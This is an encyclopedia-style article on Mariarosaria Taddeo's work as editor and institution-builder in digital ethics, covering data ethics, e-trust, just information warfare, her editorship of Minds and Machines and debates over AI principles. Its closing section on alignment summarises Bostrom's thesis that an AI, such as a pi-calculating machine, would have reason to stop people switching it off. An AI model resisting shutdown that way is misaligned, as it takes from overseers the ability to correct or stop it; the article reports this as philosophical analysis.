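# Mariarosaria Taddeo as editor and institution-builder in digital ethics

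## Digital ethics and Taddeo's route into it, to 2016

Digital ethics is the branch of ethics that studies the moral problems raised by data, algorithms (including AI) and the practices around them. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Italian philosopher, is Professor of Digital Ethics and Defence Technologies at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford. Besides writing in the field, Taddeo has spent much of her career supporting other people's work in it. She has edited special issues, anthologies and, since 2016, the journal *Minds and Machines*. She later helped build the Oxford Digital Ethics Lab, where she was deputy director under the philosopher Luciano Floridi.

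Taddeo trained in philosophy. The Oxford Internet Institute's profile, *Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo*, lists an MA from the University of Bari, with a thesis on the symbol grounding problem (how the symbols a machine manipulates could mean anything to the machine itself), and a doctorate from Padua on trust in distributed artificial systems, in which many programs share a task. The European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* dates her next post, a Marie Curie Fellowship at the University of Hertfordshire, to 2010–2012. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, she worked there on the ethics of information warfare, with support from a UNESCO chair that Floridi held. Taddeo writes in her profile for The Conversation that she then held a research fellowship in cyber security and ethics at Warwick until November 2014. The Oxford institute lists her as a researcher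 from January 2016, though a preprint she posted in September 2015 already gives its address.

### Policy vacuums

Digital ethics previously went by other names. Taddeo and the computer scientist Keith Miller trace its history in the introduction to an anthology they edited together, *Ethics and Information Technologies* (2016). They find the field's concerns in the 1940s work of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and note that many scholars date the discipline proper to a 1985 essay by the philosopher James Moor.

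In *What Is Computer Ethics?*, Moor argued that computers give people new things they can do, often with no rules for doing them. He called this gap a policy vacuum. Applying a ready-made moral theory seldom fills it, because people are usually also confused about what they are dealing with. Moor's example was the protection of computer programs. Before anyone can write a rule, someone has to decide whether a program is property at all, whether it is more like a text (which copyright protects) or a process (which a patent protects), and whether the machine-readable version is a copy of the human-readable one. The theft of office computers, by contrast, raises no question for computer ethics, because it is clear what happened and which law applies.

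Moor expected such vacuums to multiply. People can adapt a computer to any activity they can describe as inputs, outputs and the logical steps between them, so he thought computers would enter most institutions and change what those institutions are. In the 1984 American presidential election, television networks used computer projections to announce the winner while more than half the states were still voting. Moor wrote that the question had changed from how efficiently computers count votes in a fair election to what a fair election is.

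Philosophers still disagreed about whether all this amounted to a discipline. Deborah Johnson, another philosopher of computing, thought the moral problems were new versions of old ones, which ordinary moral norms could handle if somewhat extended. Moor and Floridi thought the problems were new enough to require rethinking basic concepts. Taddeo and Miller report both positions fairly, but they say they are convinced that policies for information technology will probably fail without a fundamental rethinking of information, which puts them close to Floridi.

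### Information ethics

In his theory of information ethics, Floridi argues that everything that exists can be described as information and has at least minimal moral worth. He uses the term "infosphere" for the whole environment of informational things, their properties and their relations.

The argument depends on what Floridi calls levels of abstraction, which are choices about which features of a thing to consider. One can consider a person, Mary, as an individual, a human being, an animal or a living body, and each step drops some features and so covers more things. At the most general level, Mary is an information object, a bundle of data and rules for how it behaves. Floridi illustrates this in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere* with a chess pawn. Players can replace a lost pawn with a cork, because only the piece's colour, position and permitted moves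 matter to them.

Floridi then turns to Kant, for whom only rational beings have worth in themselves. Suppose Mary irreversibly loses her reason, and later dies. Most people would still think it wrong to abuse her corpse, as Achilles abused Hector's. Neither Kant's criterion nor one based on life can explain why, since Mary has lost both her reason and her life. Floridi concludes that the lowest threshold of worth must lie in something the corpse still has, its nature as an information object, which everything else has too. From this he derives four duties: not to cause "entropy" in the infosphere, to prevent it, to remove it, and to protect and enrich the infosphere. By entropy he means the destruction, pollution or depletion of information objects, not entropy as physicists define it.

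The standard objection is that this gives moral worth to far too many things. Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, accepts that some inanimate things deserve respect but denies that this shows they have worth in themselves, since people may respect a painting or a rock for what it means to other people. Brey also argues that if worth comes simply from being an information object, then a human being is worth no more than a vat of toxic waste, and people have a weak duty to help pieces of lint flourish.

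Floridi (2008) answered in *Information Ethics* that all things can have minimal worth without having equal worth, just as all physical things have extension without being the same size. Similarly, environmental ethics can value every form of life and still treat culling as a duty. He also shifted the burden of proof, arguing that one should respect a thing by default until somebody shows that it is worthless in itself.

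The analogy with size answers the charge of equality. It is less effective against a point Brey had anticipated, that whatever makes a person worth more than the vat must be something other than being an information object. Floridi can find this at a more specific level of abstraction, where Mary is a rational or a living being, but the ranking then comes from older moral theories. He offered information ethics as a general framework, not a set of detailed prescriptions. A bank that wants to know what it may do with its customers' records would learn from it that the records deserve some care, but would learn little about how much care they deserve.

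### What is data ethics?

Floridi and Taddeo (2016) gave a more practical account of the field in *What is Data Ethics?*, their introduction to a theme issue they edited of *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*. They argue that ethicists looked first at the professional duties of people who work with computers, then at the computer, then at information, and should now look at data. They concede that the last move is probably more a matter of words than of concepts, but they think it useful because it directs attention to what every digital technology handles, including data that never become information for anybody but still trigger an action. They reject the labels "robo-ethics" and "machine ethics" for returning the focus to hardware. Taddeo's anthology with Miller nevertheless has a section on the debate those labels refer to.

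They define data ethics as the branch of ethics that studies and evaluates moral problems related to data, algorithms and corresponding practices, in order to formulate and support morally good solutions. "Data" here covers everything from generation to use, "algorithms" includes AI and robots, and "practices" ranges from programming and hacking to professional codes. The term "digital ethics" later came to cover the same subjects. Taddeo's slides for a talk, which the University of Oxford (2018) put online, present the three-part scheme of data ethics and then a diagram headed "Digital Ethics", in which innovation has to be feasible, socially acceptable and preferable for human beings.

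Floridi and Taddeo call the three parts axes. A bank that uses machine learning to score loan applicants can illustrate how they work.

The ethics of data concerns the records used to produce the score. Once the bank has merged several datasets, someone may be able to re-identify people whose names it had removed. Even if nobody can, grouping applicants by type, such as residents of one district, may expose the whole group to discrimination, a problem known as group privacy. The ethics of data also covers transparency, though Floridi and Taddeo warn that it is unclear what an organisation should disclose and to whom.

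The ethics of algorithms concerns the scoring rule. Suppose the program learns to mark down gaps in employment and so refuses more women than men, although nobody at the bank intended this. Someone has to answer for the outcome, possibly the designers or the data scientists who trained the program. The ethics of algorithms also covers how an auditor could have caught the pattern before the bank started using the program.

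The ethics of practices concerns the conduct of the people and organisations in charge. Its central topics are consent, users' privacy and secondary use. If the bank collected payment records to run current accounts, may it reuse them to judge creditworthiness? What should a professional code require of the staff who build the system?

Most problems involve more than one axis. The refusals of women in this example stem from past records, a learned rule and the absence of an audit. Because problems overlap in this way, Floridi and Taddeo describe a space in which each problem is a point with three coordinates. They infer that data ethics should be a "macroethics", one consistent framework in place of piecemeal answers. The geometry is a loose metaphor, because it sets no scale along any axis and no way of trading one against another. The axes help ensure that an inquiry into the bank leaves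 nothing out, but judging whether the gap between men and women is unjust requires a theory of fairness, which the axes do not supply.

The map was also not drawn from a neutral position. Floridi and Taddeo describe the task as avoiding both public rejection and over-rigid law. Their example of the first is care.data, the British health service's programme for pooling patient records, and their example of the second is a set of amendments proposed in the European Parliament to the EU's data protection regulation. Defenders of those amendments would hardly have called them over-rigid. *Making sense of data ethics*, a study of European policy-making, connects the rise of data ethics initiatives to the same reform and examines whose interests shaped the definitions.

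The theme issue's fourteen papers came out of a workshop in Oxford in December 2015, which the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's new national centre for data science, had funded. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release *What is data ethics?* (2016), the workshop was meant to determine the Turing Institute's research agenda. The papers ranged widely, and The Living Library, a digest of research on governance, lists one on human rights in scientific research with big data and another on whether patients have a duty to let researchers use their health records.

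### Can artificial agents trust?

Taddeo had begun editing six years earlier, in 2010, with a double issue of *Knowledge, Technology & Policy* on trust in technology, a narrower topic that came out of her doctorate. In *Trust in Technology*, her introduction to its twelve papers, she asked whether people can trust an artefact or only one another, and whether trust can arise online at all. She then edited a second special issue with Floridi, for *Ethics and Information Technology*. Their editorial, *The case for e-trust* (Taddeo and Floridi, 2010), describes trust as a relationship in which one agent decides to depend on another's foreseeable behaviour to fulfil its expectations. E-trust is trust that develops in digital settings or involves artificial agents.

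That wording leaves out feelings and motives, and much of the dispute is about this omission. Many philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance. A person relies on a shelf to hold books, but a shelf that collapses has not betrayed anyone. If trusting something involves attributing motives to it, it seems that people can rely on software but not trust it.

Taddeo (2010) gave her own answer in *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, which works without psychology and starts from an idealised rational agent that picks the best option for reaching its goal. For example, a purchasing program might delegate a price search to a second program. If the second program is trustworthy, the first can delegate without checking every result. The relation between the two then has an additional property, which Taddeo identifies as e-trust and which reduces the effort the first program has to spend. On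 this account artificial agents can trust one another, and an observer can assess how much they do. A critic who thinks trust requires motives will reply that Taddeo has described only reliance that saves effort. The two sides mean different things by "trust", a conceptual muddle of the kind Moor had in mind, so argument about programs alone cannot resolve their disagreement.

Taddeo, who edited the 2010 issue, gave plenty of space to people who disagreed with her. She summarises a paper by Nickel, Franssen and Kroes, who conclude that any workable notion of trustworthy technology differs significantly from trust between persons, and one by Pitt, who holds that trust in technology is really trust in the people who design and build it. Durante (2010), in *What is the model of trust for multi-agent systems?*, weighs the hypothesis that only reliance applies to artificial agents against a rival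 hypothesis. Turilli, Vaccaro and Taddeo (2010), in *The case of online trust*, defend the more modest claim that people can trust an online identity if it persists over time and leaves enough data for others to judge its reputation. Pagallo (2010), in *Robotrust and legal responsibility*, argued that the law was for the first time holding people responsible for what an artificial system decides autonomously.

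### What an editor can decide

This work brought together writing by sociologists, lawyers and philosophers, though it did not settle whether machines can trust. Taddeo's stated aim was a debate across disciplines and a less fragmented literature. Choosing the topic is an editor's earliest power, and perhaps the least visible, since readers rarely notice the topics for which nobody proposed a special issue.

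An editor can also build a circle of contributors by commissioning the same writers again. Durante and Pagallo both wrote for the 2010 issue, and both reappear in Buchanan and Taddeo (2015), *Information societies, ethical enquiries*, a special issue of *Philosophy & Technology*. But the 2015 papers came from a conference, so its programme had already narrowed the choice of writers, and the field was small.

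Selection is the most important part of editing an anthology, because students may take the contents page for the canon. Taddeo and Miller say they do not aim to set a canon, and they call their six-section scheme partial. The section on theory has papers by Moor, Tavani, Floridi, Bynum and Rogerson. The next section opens with an article by Johnson, who denies that computer systems can be moral agents, so the selection was not partisan. The editors also included Taddeo's own paper on information warfare. They had no space for online trust and referred readers to her two special issues on the subject.

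It is hard to tell from the volumes how much of this was Taddeo's doing. She was the sole editor of only one of these collections, the 2010 issue, and even there she thanked Floridi and the publisher for the support she needed to develop and finish it.

Taddeo's Hertfordshire fellowship concentrated on training her as a researcher, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*. On her Oxford Internet Institute page, she now invites doctoral proposals on the ethics of digital technologies and particularly encourages work on high-risk domains, listing national defence and security first.

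## The edited volumes on information warfare, 2012 to 2017

After the Hertfordshire fellowship, Taddeo continued to work on the ethics of information warfare. In information warfare, states or other political actors use information and communication technologies to attack, disrupt or control an opponent's resources, with or without physical violence. Between 2012 and 2017 she developed a theory of when such warfare is just, co-edited two books on the subject and contributed to a NATO research centre's project on it.

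### A war without casualties

Just war theory sets moral conditions for starting a war and for fighting it. Orend (2014), in *Fog in the Fifth Dimension*, lists six conditions for starting one. A state needs a just cause, which usually means defending itself or another country against aggression. It must have the right intention and some probability of success, it must have tried every reasonable alternative, and the proper authority must declare the war in public. The wrong must also be serious enough to be worth a war. Once fighting begins, the most important condition is discrimination, which means soldiers may aim only at people and things that belong to the enemy's war effort.

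Philosophers and lawyers worked out these conditions for violence against people and territory, but a cyber attack may destroy only data. In 2007, during a dispute over a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic, and for nearly a week Estonians could not reach their government or banks online. Orend attributes the attack to Russia, which denied it. In 2010 Stuxnet, a malicious program that many people attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Neither attack seems to have killed anyone.

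Taddeo (2014), in *Information Warfare and Just War Theory*, identifies three conditions that become hard to apply to such attacks, including last resort. She imagines two states in a tense dispute, one of which could end the crisis by disabling the other's computer networks without hurting anybody. Just war theory treats this as a first strike, so the state has to hold back and will probably fight a bloody war later. The dilemma is less severe than she suggests, because she assumes that the strike would calm the other side. A real government would have to guess, and an opponent whose networks have just failed may well conclude that an invasion is coming. Orend mentions this use of cyber strikes, to weaken a target before a physical attack.

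Taddeo's case is stronger on the condition that a war should do more good than harm. If only casualties and physical damage count as harm, erasing a database of rare historical records is harmless, and almost any bloodless attack will meet the condition. Discrimination between combatants and civilians is difficult because civilians can join an attack from home, without a uniform. When she presented the argument in Rome in 2013, she added that a government might put its whole population under surveillance to find these fighters, infringing everyone's privacy.

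### The Ethics of Information Warfare

Floridi and Taddeo edited *The Ethics of Information Warfare* (2014), a Springer volume with three parts of four chapters each. The first part is about the concept of information warfare, the second about just war theory, and the third about alternatives to it, chiefly virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. Neelie Kroes, then the European Commissioner for digital policy, wrote an afterword on robots and warfare.

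*The ethics of information warfare* (2014) covers robots because Taddeo defines information warfare widely. She includes armed robots and battlefield communications along with cyber attacks, on the ground that all of them serve to disrupt an enemy. The book includes Shannon Vallor on armed robots and military virtue, and John Sullins on deception in robotic and cyber warfare. A drawback of the wide definition is that the difficulty Taddeo finds in counting harm affects only part of what it covers. A robot that kills soldiers raises questions about responsibility, but just war theorists have no trouble recognising what it does as harm.

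At least two of the contributors, the philosophers Randall Dipert and George Lucas, had worked on the subject with the Hertfordshire group before. Orend's references include papers they gave at a workshop there in July 2011, during Taddeo's fellowship.

Orend thinks the old theory needs some adjustment but still works. He places himself between the sceptics, who deny that there is any such thing as cyberwar, and the "salesmen", who compare Stuxnet to Hiroshima. On just cause, he considers whether the concept of aggression should expand. An attack that crashed the stock market and cost millions of people billions of dollars might do more lasting damage than a missile that killed three soldiers on border patrol. If the missile counts as aggression, perhaps the crash should too. Yet he concludes that a cyber strike probably justifies only a cyber response, and that anyone who wants to respond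 with physical force bears the burden of proof. These two positions are hard to reconcile. If the crash is the worse injury, and the missile would justify armed defence, Orend needs a further reason why the crash would justify only a cyber response.

He is firmer about discrimination. The attack on Estonia violated civilian immunity because it cut ordinary people off from their money, and he suggests that they might deserve compensation. Stuxnet was aimed at a single nuclear programme and erased itself afterwards, so he thinks just war theory could permit that kind of strike.

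Denning and Strawser (2014), in *Moral Cyber Weapons*, go further and argue that states sometimes have a duty to use cyber weapons. They start from the principle that a commander pursuing a just goal should not impose unnecessary risk or cause unnecessary harm. Suppose soldiers can choose between a large bomb that would burn the surrounding fields and kill bystanders, a smaller bomb that would destroy only the enemy's building, and a weapon that would leave even the building intact. If all three are equally likely to succeed, the soldiers must choose the last. Cyber weapons are often like the last one. Their operators are far from danger, and a network may be running again within hours or days, while rebuilding a bombed power grid can take months or years. Denning and Strawser conclude that a military must replace a manned physical attack with a remote cyber attack whenever it can do so without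 losing significant capability.

This duty applies only where the physical attack would already have been just. It could not justify the attack on Estonia, because a quarrel over a statue did not warrant military action of any kind. Denning and Strawser also count greater harm to bystanders as a "loss of capability". When critics object that cyber weapons spread out of control, they can therefore reply that such weapons fall outside the principle. This reply protects the principle but leaves open how many real attacks would satisfy it.

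Stuxnet is the hardest case for Denning and Strawser, because it infected tens of thousands of computers that had nothing to do with Iran's centrifuges. Lucas, who wrote another chapter in the volume, does not regard those infections as harm. Denning and Strawser do, because the owners had to spend time and money removing the program and had become unwitting accomplices in an attack. They decline to settle whether a slight harm to many people is worse than a severe harm to a few, which makes it hard to say whether bombing the plant would have been better or worse than using Stuxnet.

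Dipert was more pessimistic about the theory. In *Cyberwars* (2010), an article from his own university, the University at Buffalo, he predicted a long "Cyber Cold War" of limited but frequent damage, while nations and corporations tested their weapons. He compared this to the early nuclear age, when governments with little idea of how to use their new weapons relied on game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. *The Future Impact of a Long Period of Limited Cyberwarfare* (Dipert 2014) is about the same prediction. Orend gives an example of what such a period might look like. Between May and December 2010, India and Pakistan exchanged more than a thousand cyber attacks, most of which only defaced websites. Just war theory is awkward to apply to such a conflict because its conditions concern a decision to go to war. There may be no such decision, and perhaps no single attack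 serious enough to be a just cause.

D. Hurst reviewed the volume in January 2015 for *Choice*, a magazine for academic librarians, and recommended it to readers from advanced undergraduates to researchers. *Choice* reviews are short and help librarians decide what to buy, so the recommendation is weak evidence of what specialists thought of the arguments.

### Rome and Oxford

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training body in Tallinn, began a project on the ethics of cyber conflict in 2013. That November it held a day-and-a-half workshop at the Centre for High Defence Studies in Rome for about fifty soldiers, academics, lawyers and policymakers. Glorioso and Osula (2014) published the proceedings as *1st Workshop on Ethics of Cyber Conflict* and thanked Taddeo for "her knowledge and vision throughout the project".

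The papers by Floridi and Taddeo open the proceedings. Floridi argued that people should develop new ethical theories instead of patching old ones, and that information warfare calls for an information ethics. In the next paper, Bill Boothby of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy started instead from existing law, which he described as incomplete but already reaching every aspect of armed conflict. He cited a clause in the Hague Conventions under which the principles of humanity protect people in cases that no specific rule covers. Orend had written that there was no international law whatsoever on information warfare. Boothby's account suggests that Orend could only have meant that there was no treaty specifically about it.

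Glorioso (2015) edited a selection of the workshop papers as *Cyber-conflicts*, a special issue of *Philosophy & Technology*. Its introduction, *Cyber conflicts* (2015), describes the workshop as an attempt to start an interdisciplinary debate about gaps in regulation. Catalogues list Glorioso as the only editor, so Taddeo seems to have contributed to the issue through her work on the project behind it.

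The issue continued an argument that began five years earlier. Cook (2010), a philosopher at the US Air Force Academy, had replied to Dipert that cyberwarfare differs from older kinds of war only in degree, and that the just war tradition still applies. He called the view he opposed the "claim of disanalogy". Bringsjord and Licato (2015) set out to prove that claim in *By disanalogy, cyberwarfare is utterly new*. They built a general theory of arguing from the differences between two things, then used it to argue that cyberwarfare is fundamentally new compared with both physical war and espionage. They concluded that the ideas of Augustine and Aquinas, two founders of just war theory, need radical extension.

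The computer scientist Bruce Christianson accepted Bringsjord and Licato's argument in *Not just cyberwarfare* (2015), but thought it proved that analogy had never been enough to extend the theory to modern physical warfare either. If so, cyberwarfare is not the special case they took it to be. It is also unclear how philosophers have managed to apply the theory to aircraft and submarines. Perhaps they never relied on analogy, but took the conditions to be general from the start.

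In the same issue, Edward Barrett's "Reliable old wineskins" argued that the just war tradition can still guide military cyber operations. Part of Taddeo's argument supports him. She accepts that a war should do more good than harm, but faults the criteria people use to measure harm. A theorist who kept all the tradition's conditions and counted the loss of data as harm could accept most of her diagnosis, so her position is closer to Barrett's than her talk of radical novelty suggests.

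In November 2014 the NATO centre held another workshop, this time with the University of Oxford. Taddeo and Glorioso then edited *Ethics and Policies for Cyber Operations*, which Springer published in December 2016 in its Philosophical Studies Series. Taddeo's own chapter, *Just information warfare* (2016), has almost the same abstract as her 2014 chapter. She had also made the argument in the Rome proceedings, where she listed a further version as forthcoming in the journal *Topoi*. Three of these four publications appeared in volumes she had edited or came from a project she had helped to guide. This made her theory easy to find, but it is not evidence that others adopted it.

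### Just information warfare

Taddeo's answer to the problem is to merge just war theory with Floridi's information ethics, so that data and computer systems also have a minimal right to exist. She proposes three principles:

- A state ought to wage information warfare only against entities that endanger or disrupt the well-being of the infosphere.
- It ought to wage information warfare to preserve that well-being.
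- It ought not to wage information warfare to promote that well-being.

She compares information warfare to policing. The police stop crimes but have no role in improving a city's architecture. Similarly, a state may repair the damage an attacker has done to the infosphere but may not use force to improve it. The response must also cause less "entropy", in Floridi's sense of destruction or depletion, than it removes.

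Taddeo applies these principles to the three conditions that had caused trouble. A state may launch an early cyber strike if it would avert a physical war, because the war would destroy more. Lost data now count as harm. She also replaces the distinction between soldiers and civilians with one between licit and illicit targets. Anything that damages the infosphere, whether military or civilian, is a licit target.

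If hackers working for one state wipe the records of a bank in another and injure nobody, Taddeo holds that they have wronged the records themselves. The hackers and their software have therefore lost their own right to be left alone. They would have done no harm if only casualties and physical damage counted. On her view, the bank's state may disable the servers behind the attack but may not go on to redesign the attacking country's internet, even to improve it.

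So far the theory gives a sensible answer, but it is less clear about how strong the state's response may be. Taddeo provides no way to measure entropy. If the hackers had wiped the same amount of expired advertising data, the loss would surely have been smaller, and she can say so because she ranks things by what they contribute to the flourishing of the infosphere. But it is hard to explain why a savings ledger contributes more than old advertisements without mentioning the people whose savings it records.

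Her rule about targets is more worrying. Floridi told the Rome workshop that about a million computers took part in the attack on Estonia. In such attacks, many owners do not know that somebody has taken over their machines. If hackers used such machines against the bank, Taddeo's wording would make the machines licit targets whether or not their owners were at fault. She deliberately leaves moral responsibility aside, following earlier work in which Floridi and Jeff Sanders treat a program as the source of a good or bad action without blaming it. This makes sense for a computer virus, but when people are involved, responsibility is much of what the old rule of discrimination was meant to track. Her requirement of proportionality would limit the damage to these owners, but it does not explain why they are liable to any.

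Orend's approach gives a simpler reason to condemn the attack on the bank. As in Estonia, the attackers have deliberately interfered with the lives of civilians, which is wrong whether or not the records have rights.

### Harm to people

Matt Sleat, a political theorist at the University of Sheffield, objected to the foundation of Taddeo's theory. In *Just cyber war?*, Sleat (2017) argues that harm to people, not harm to information, should determine whether a cyber attack is a just cause for war. In the case of the bank, one would ask how many customers could not pay their rent, how long this lasted, and whether they ever recovered their savings. People can compare the answers with the harm a military response would cause. If the bank restored everything from a backup overnight, the attack would have done people little harm and so would give little cause for war.

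Taddeo's 2014 chapter suggests a possible reply. Like Floridi in his answer to Brey, she stresses that informational things have only minimal rights, and she adds that other moral perspectives can enrich the informational one. This works less well against Sleat, because if human interests settle every difficult case, the ledger's rights make no difference. Her best example is the destruction of historical records, which might leave nobody poorer or less safe, but Sleat can count that loss too, because people have an interest in knowing their own history, as Brey's argument about paintings would suggest. The two views would differ only over an attack on data that mattered to nobody, now or later, and few people would think such an attack could justify a war.

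*The Ethics of Cyber Attack*, a 2020 paper in the *Journal of Military Ethics* on attacks against critical national infrastructure, groups Taddeo with Dipert and criticises existing approaches for neglecting the aftermath of an attack. It proposes judging cyber attacks by their effect on the common good. Orend had begun to address the aftermath in the 2014 volume, where he proposed that attackers should help clean up and restore what they had damaged, and that states should publicly explain why they had used a cyber strike.

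## Editing Minds and Machines since 2016

In 2016, Taddeo became editor-in-chief of *Minds and Machines*, a quarterly journal of AI, philosophy and cognitive science. According to the encyclopaedia article *Minds and Machines*, it began in 1991 under James Fetzer. James Moor, whose essay on policy vacuums had helped to found computer ethics, edited it from 2001 to 2010, and Gregory Wheeler from 2011 to 2016. Kluwer published it at first, but Springer had taken over by 2007, when the robotics website Conscious Robots posted the notice *Journal for Artificial Intelligence, Philosophy and Cognitive Science*.

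Floridi had written for the journal long before Taddeo arrived. In 2004, he and Jeff Sanders published a paper there on the morality of artificial agents, which became one of the journal's most cited. He set out his method of levels of abstraction there in 2008. The journal also published a 2014 symposium on his book *The Philosophy of Information*.

Taddeo also took over Springer's Philosophical Studies Series in 2016, according to an older Oxford profile, Saïd Business School's *Mariarosaria Taddeo*. Wilfrid Sellars and Keith Lehrer founded the book series, which covers most branches of philosophy, in 1974. Taddeo seems to have since handed it to Massimo Durante, who had written for her 2010 issue on trust. Palgrave's *About this book series* lists Durante as series editor, but an earlier sentence on the page still names Taddeo as the editor-in-chief for authors to contact and gives Durante's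 email address. Sorbonne University Abu Dhabi's *Dr. Mariarosaria Taddeo*, a profile from 2024 or later, credits her with both editorships, but her current Oxford Internet Institute page mentions only the journal.

### Letters on cyber conflict

Taddeo opened her first issue, in September 2016, with a two-page editorial, "Philosophy and Computing in Information Societies". In the next issue she returned to the dispute over whether cyberwar is new. In *On the risks of relying on analogies to understand cyber conflicts*, Taddeo (2016) criticises lawyers who hold that existing law on armed conflict covers cyber attacks and only needs careful interpretation. She grants that analogies with older wars were useful at first, when the alternative was no regulation, but she thinks that in the longer run they produce ad hoc rules and hide what is new about cyber conflicts.

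Taddeo's example is deterrence. In the "brinkmanship" model of nuclear deterrence, a state must know who is threatening it, have the means to retaliate and convince the attacker that it will. She accepts that states can meet the last two conditions online, but they often cannot tell who attacked them. A government that doesn't know its attacker can hardly estimate what the attacker stands to gain or lose. She concludes that cyber deterrence needs its own game-theoretic models.

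This is a good objection to one model but a weaker one to analogy in general. Taddeo had to compare the two cases to find where brinkmanship fails, and a lawyer who reasons by analogy can make the same comparison and adjust the rule. She partly accepts this when she describes good analogies as a ladder to discard after climbing it.

She proposes a framework with three pillars in place of analogy. Political ontology is the study of what exists in a cyber conflict, including the environment, the agents and the kinds of power they exert. "Political constructionism" is her own term for designing policies, norms and laws the way one designs an artefact, to meet stated requirements with the resources available. The third pillar, data ethics, provides the purpose of the design.

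If governments wanted a rule against wiping hospital records, ontology would help them decide whether deleting data is an attack and whether a program can be an attacker. Constructionism would require them to specify what the rule has to achieve and who could enforce it. They would then need data ethics to weigh the records against, for instance, a government's interest in disabling a server that a hostile army shares with the hospital. On this point the letter contains only the 2016 definition of data ethics, which refers to "morally good solutions" without specifying which solutions are good. Taddeo warns that the alternative to her framework is a "cyber backlash", in which governments slow down digitisation to protect trust in the economy and in politics. She gives no evidence that any government was considering this.

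In *Cyber Conflicts and Political Power in Information Societies*, Taddeo (2017) asks what a state would gain by winning a cyber conflict. Wellington could defeat Napoleon for good at Waterloo, but a state that blocks a cyber attack has stopped only that attack, and a successful defence may reveal capabilities that help the next attacker. Her modern counterpart to Waterloo is the agreement between the American and Chinese presidents to stop state-run cyber attacks between their countries. She concludes that power in cyberspace depends more on the ability to resolve conflicts than on the ability to win them.

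The example is awkward for her argument in two ways. The United States could negotiate with China only because it was confident that China was behind the attacks, so attribution was less of an obstacle here than the 2016 letter suggests. It is also unclear whether the bargain explains the two states' power or the reverse. China and the United States could strike a bargain that smaller states could not, perhaps because they were already powerful on other grounds. Taddeo says that powerful actors will "impose" their strategies on others, which presupposes power of a familiar kind. American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement by late 2018.

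Her evidence for escalation also contains an error. She writes that cyber attacks rose from 480 million to 1.6 billion in 2016, but the web address she cites refers to 1.6 billion leaked records. One breach can leak millions of records, so the figure is a poor measure of how often attacks occur.

Taddeo later published short pieces in the journal on deterrence by norms and on trust in digital technologies (both 2017), on AI in cybersecurity and on whether cybersecurity is a public good (both 2019), and on digital governance during the COVID-19 pandemic (2020).

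### Forty-seven principles and their critics

By 2018 companies, governments and professional bodies had produced so many lists of principles for AI that they were hard to compare. AI4People, a project that the think tank Atomium-EISMD set up in 2017 with Floridi as chair, tried to consolidate them. Atomium-EISMD announced that *Minds and Machines* had published the project's first-year results. Floridi and twelve co-authors, including Ugo Pagallo but not Taddeo, had found 47 principles in six documents and reduced them to five.

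Four of the five principles come from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. The fifth is explicability, which the paper divides into intelligibility (how the system works) and accountability (who is responsible for how it works). Floridi and his co-authors argue that the other principles depend on it. If a bank's program refuses a loan, nobody can tell whether it treated the applicant justly without some idea of why it refused, and the applicant has no remedy unless somebody answers for the decision. The University of Oxford's *Defining A New Ethics for the Digital Age*, a submission to Britain's national assessment of research, instead describes explicability as explainability for experts and transparency for everyone else, which leaves out accountability, the part most useful to the applicant.

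The paper ended with twenty policy recommendations. The University of Oxford says it influenced the European Commission, and the evidence is fairly good. The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which the Commission's expert group published in 2019, cite Floridi and include explicability among their four principles. However, Floridi sat on that expert group, so the guidelines do not show that the paper convinced outsiders. The university also had a financial interest in the claim, since its funding depends partly on submissions claiming such influence.

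The same journal published critics of the framework. In "A Misdirected Principle with a Catch" (2019), Scott Robbins argued that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. A loan refusal requires an explanation because it can harm somebody, but many uses of AI are harmless and don't require one. The catch, he argued, is that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and anyone who knows that could write the rules down and use ordinary automation. His point about harm seems right. The catch is less convincing, because recognising a bad reason is much easier than listing all the good ones. An auditor who learns that a bank's program marks applicants down for gaps in employment can object without knowing the best formula for predicting default.

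Thilo Hagendorff made a broader attack in "The Ethics of AI Ethics" (2020). He compared 22 sets of guidelines, including AI4People's, and found that about four in five covered accountability, privacy and fairness. He noted that engineers can at least attempt technical fixes for these problems. The guidelines contained much less about the political abuse of AI, its environmental costs or the badly paid workers who label its data. He also argued that guidelines rarely change what developers do, because developers face no penalty for ignoring them and are under commercial pressure to do so. He cites an experiment in which software engineers and students responded to ethical dilemmas from their work. Those told to consider a professional code of ethics answered much like those who had not seen it.

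The experiment tested a single reading of one code, so it cannot show that guidelines never work. It also concerned developers, whereas AI4People addressed its recommendations mainly to governments, which can impose penalties. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does impose them, and its preamble refers to the 2019 guidelines. Hagendorff's complaint about omissions is harder to answer, because if the lists neglected the same subjects, combining them into five principles would not add those subjects back.

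Members of Floridi's circle soon wrote in the journal about the gap between principles and practice. Jessica Morley, Anat Elhalal and Floridi proposed "Ethics as a Service" (2021), and Jakob Mökander and Floridi wrote a commentary on ethics-based auditing the same year. As in her 2010 issue on trust, Taddeo had published a position close to her own along with serious objections to it.

### AI alignment

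AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published one of the journal's best-known papers on it, "The Superintelligent Will", in 2012, four years before Taddeo took over. He defended two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not have any goal that humans would recognise as good. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to share some intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, keeping their final goals unchanged and acquiring resources. For example, a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would still have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't calculate more digits once it was off.

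Under Taddeo, the journal published Mario Verdicchio and Deborah Johnson's sceptical response to public fears about AI. The paper appeared in a special issue on ethics and AI that began with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks from AI. According to the summary by Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge (2017) in *Editor's Introduction*, Verdicchio and Johnson think that much public fear comes from crediting machines with the autonomy of human agents. They argue that disaster scenarios overlook the people who would have to cooperate, and so give a future superintelligence almost magical powers. The guest editors were not wholly persuaded. They pointed out that people also worry about unjust decisions by algorithms, and that this worry does not rest on an inflated idea of autonomy.

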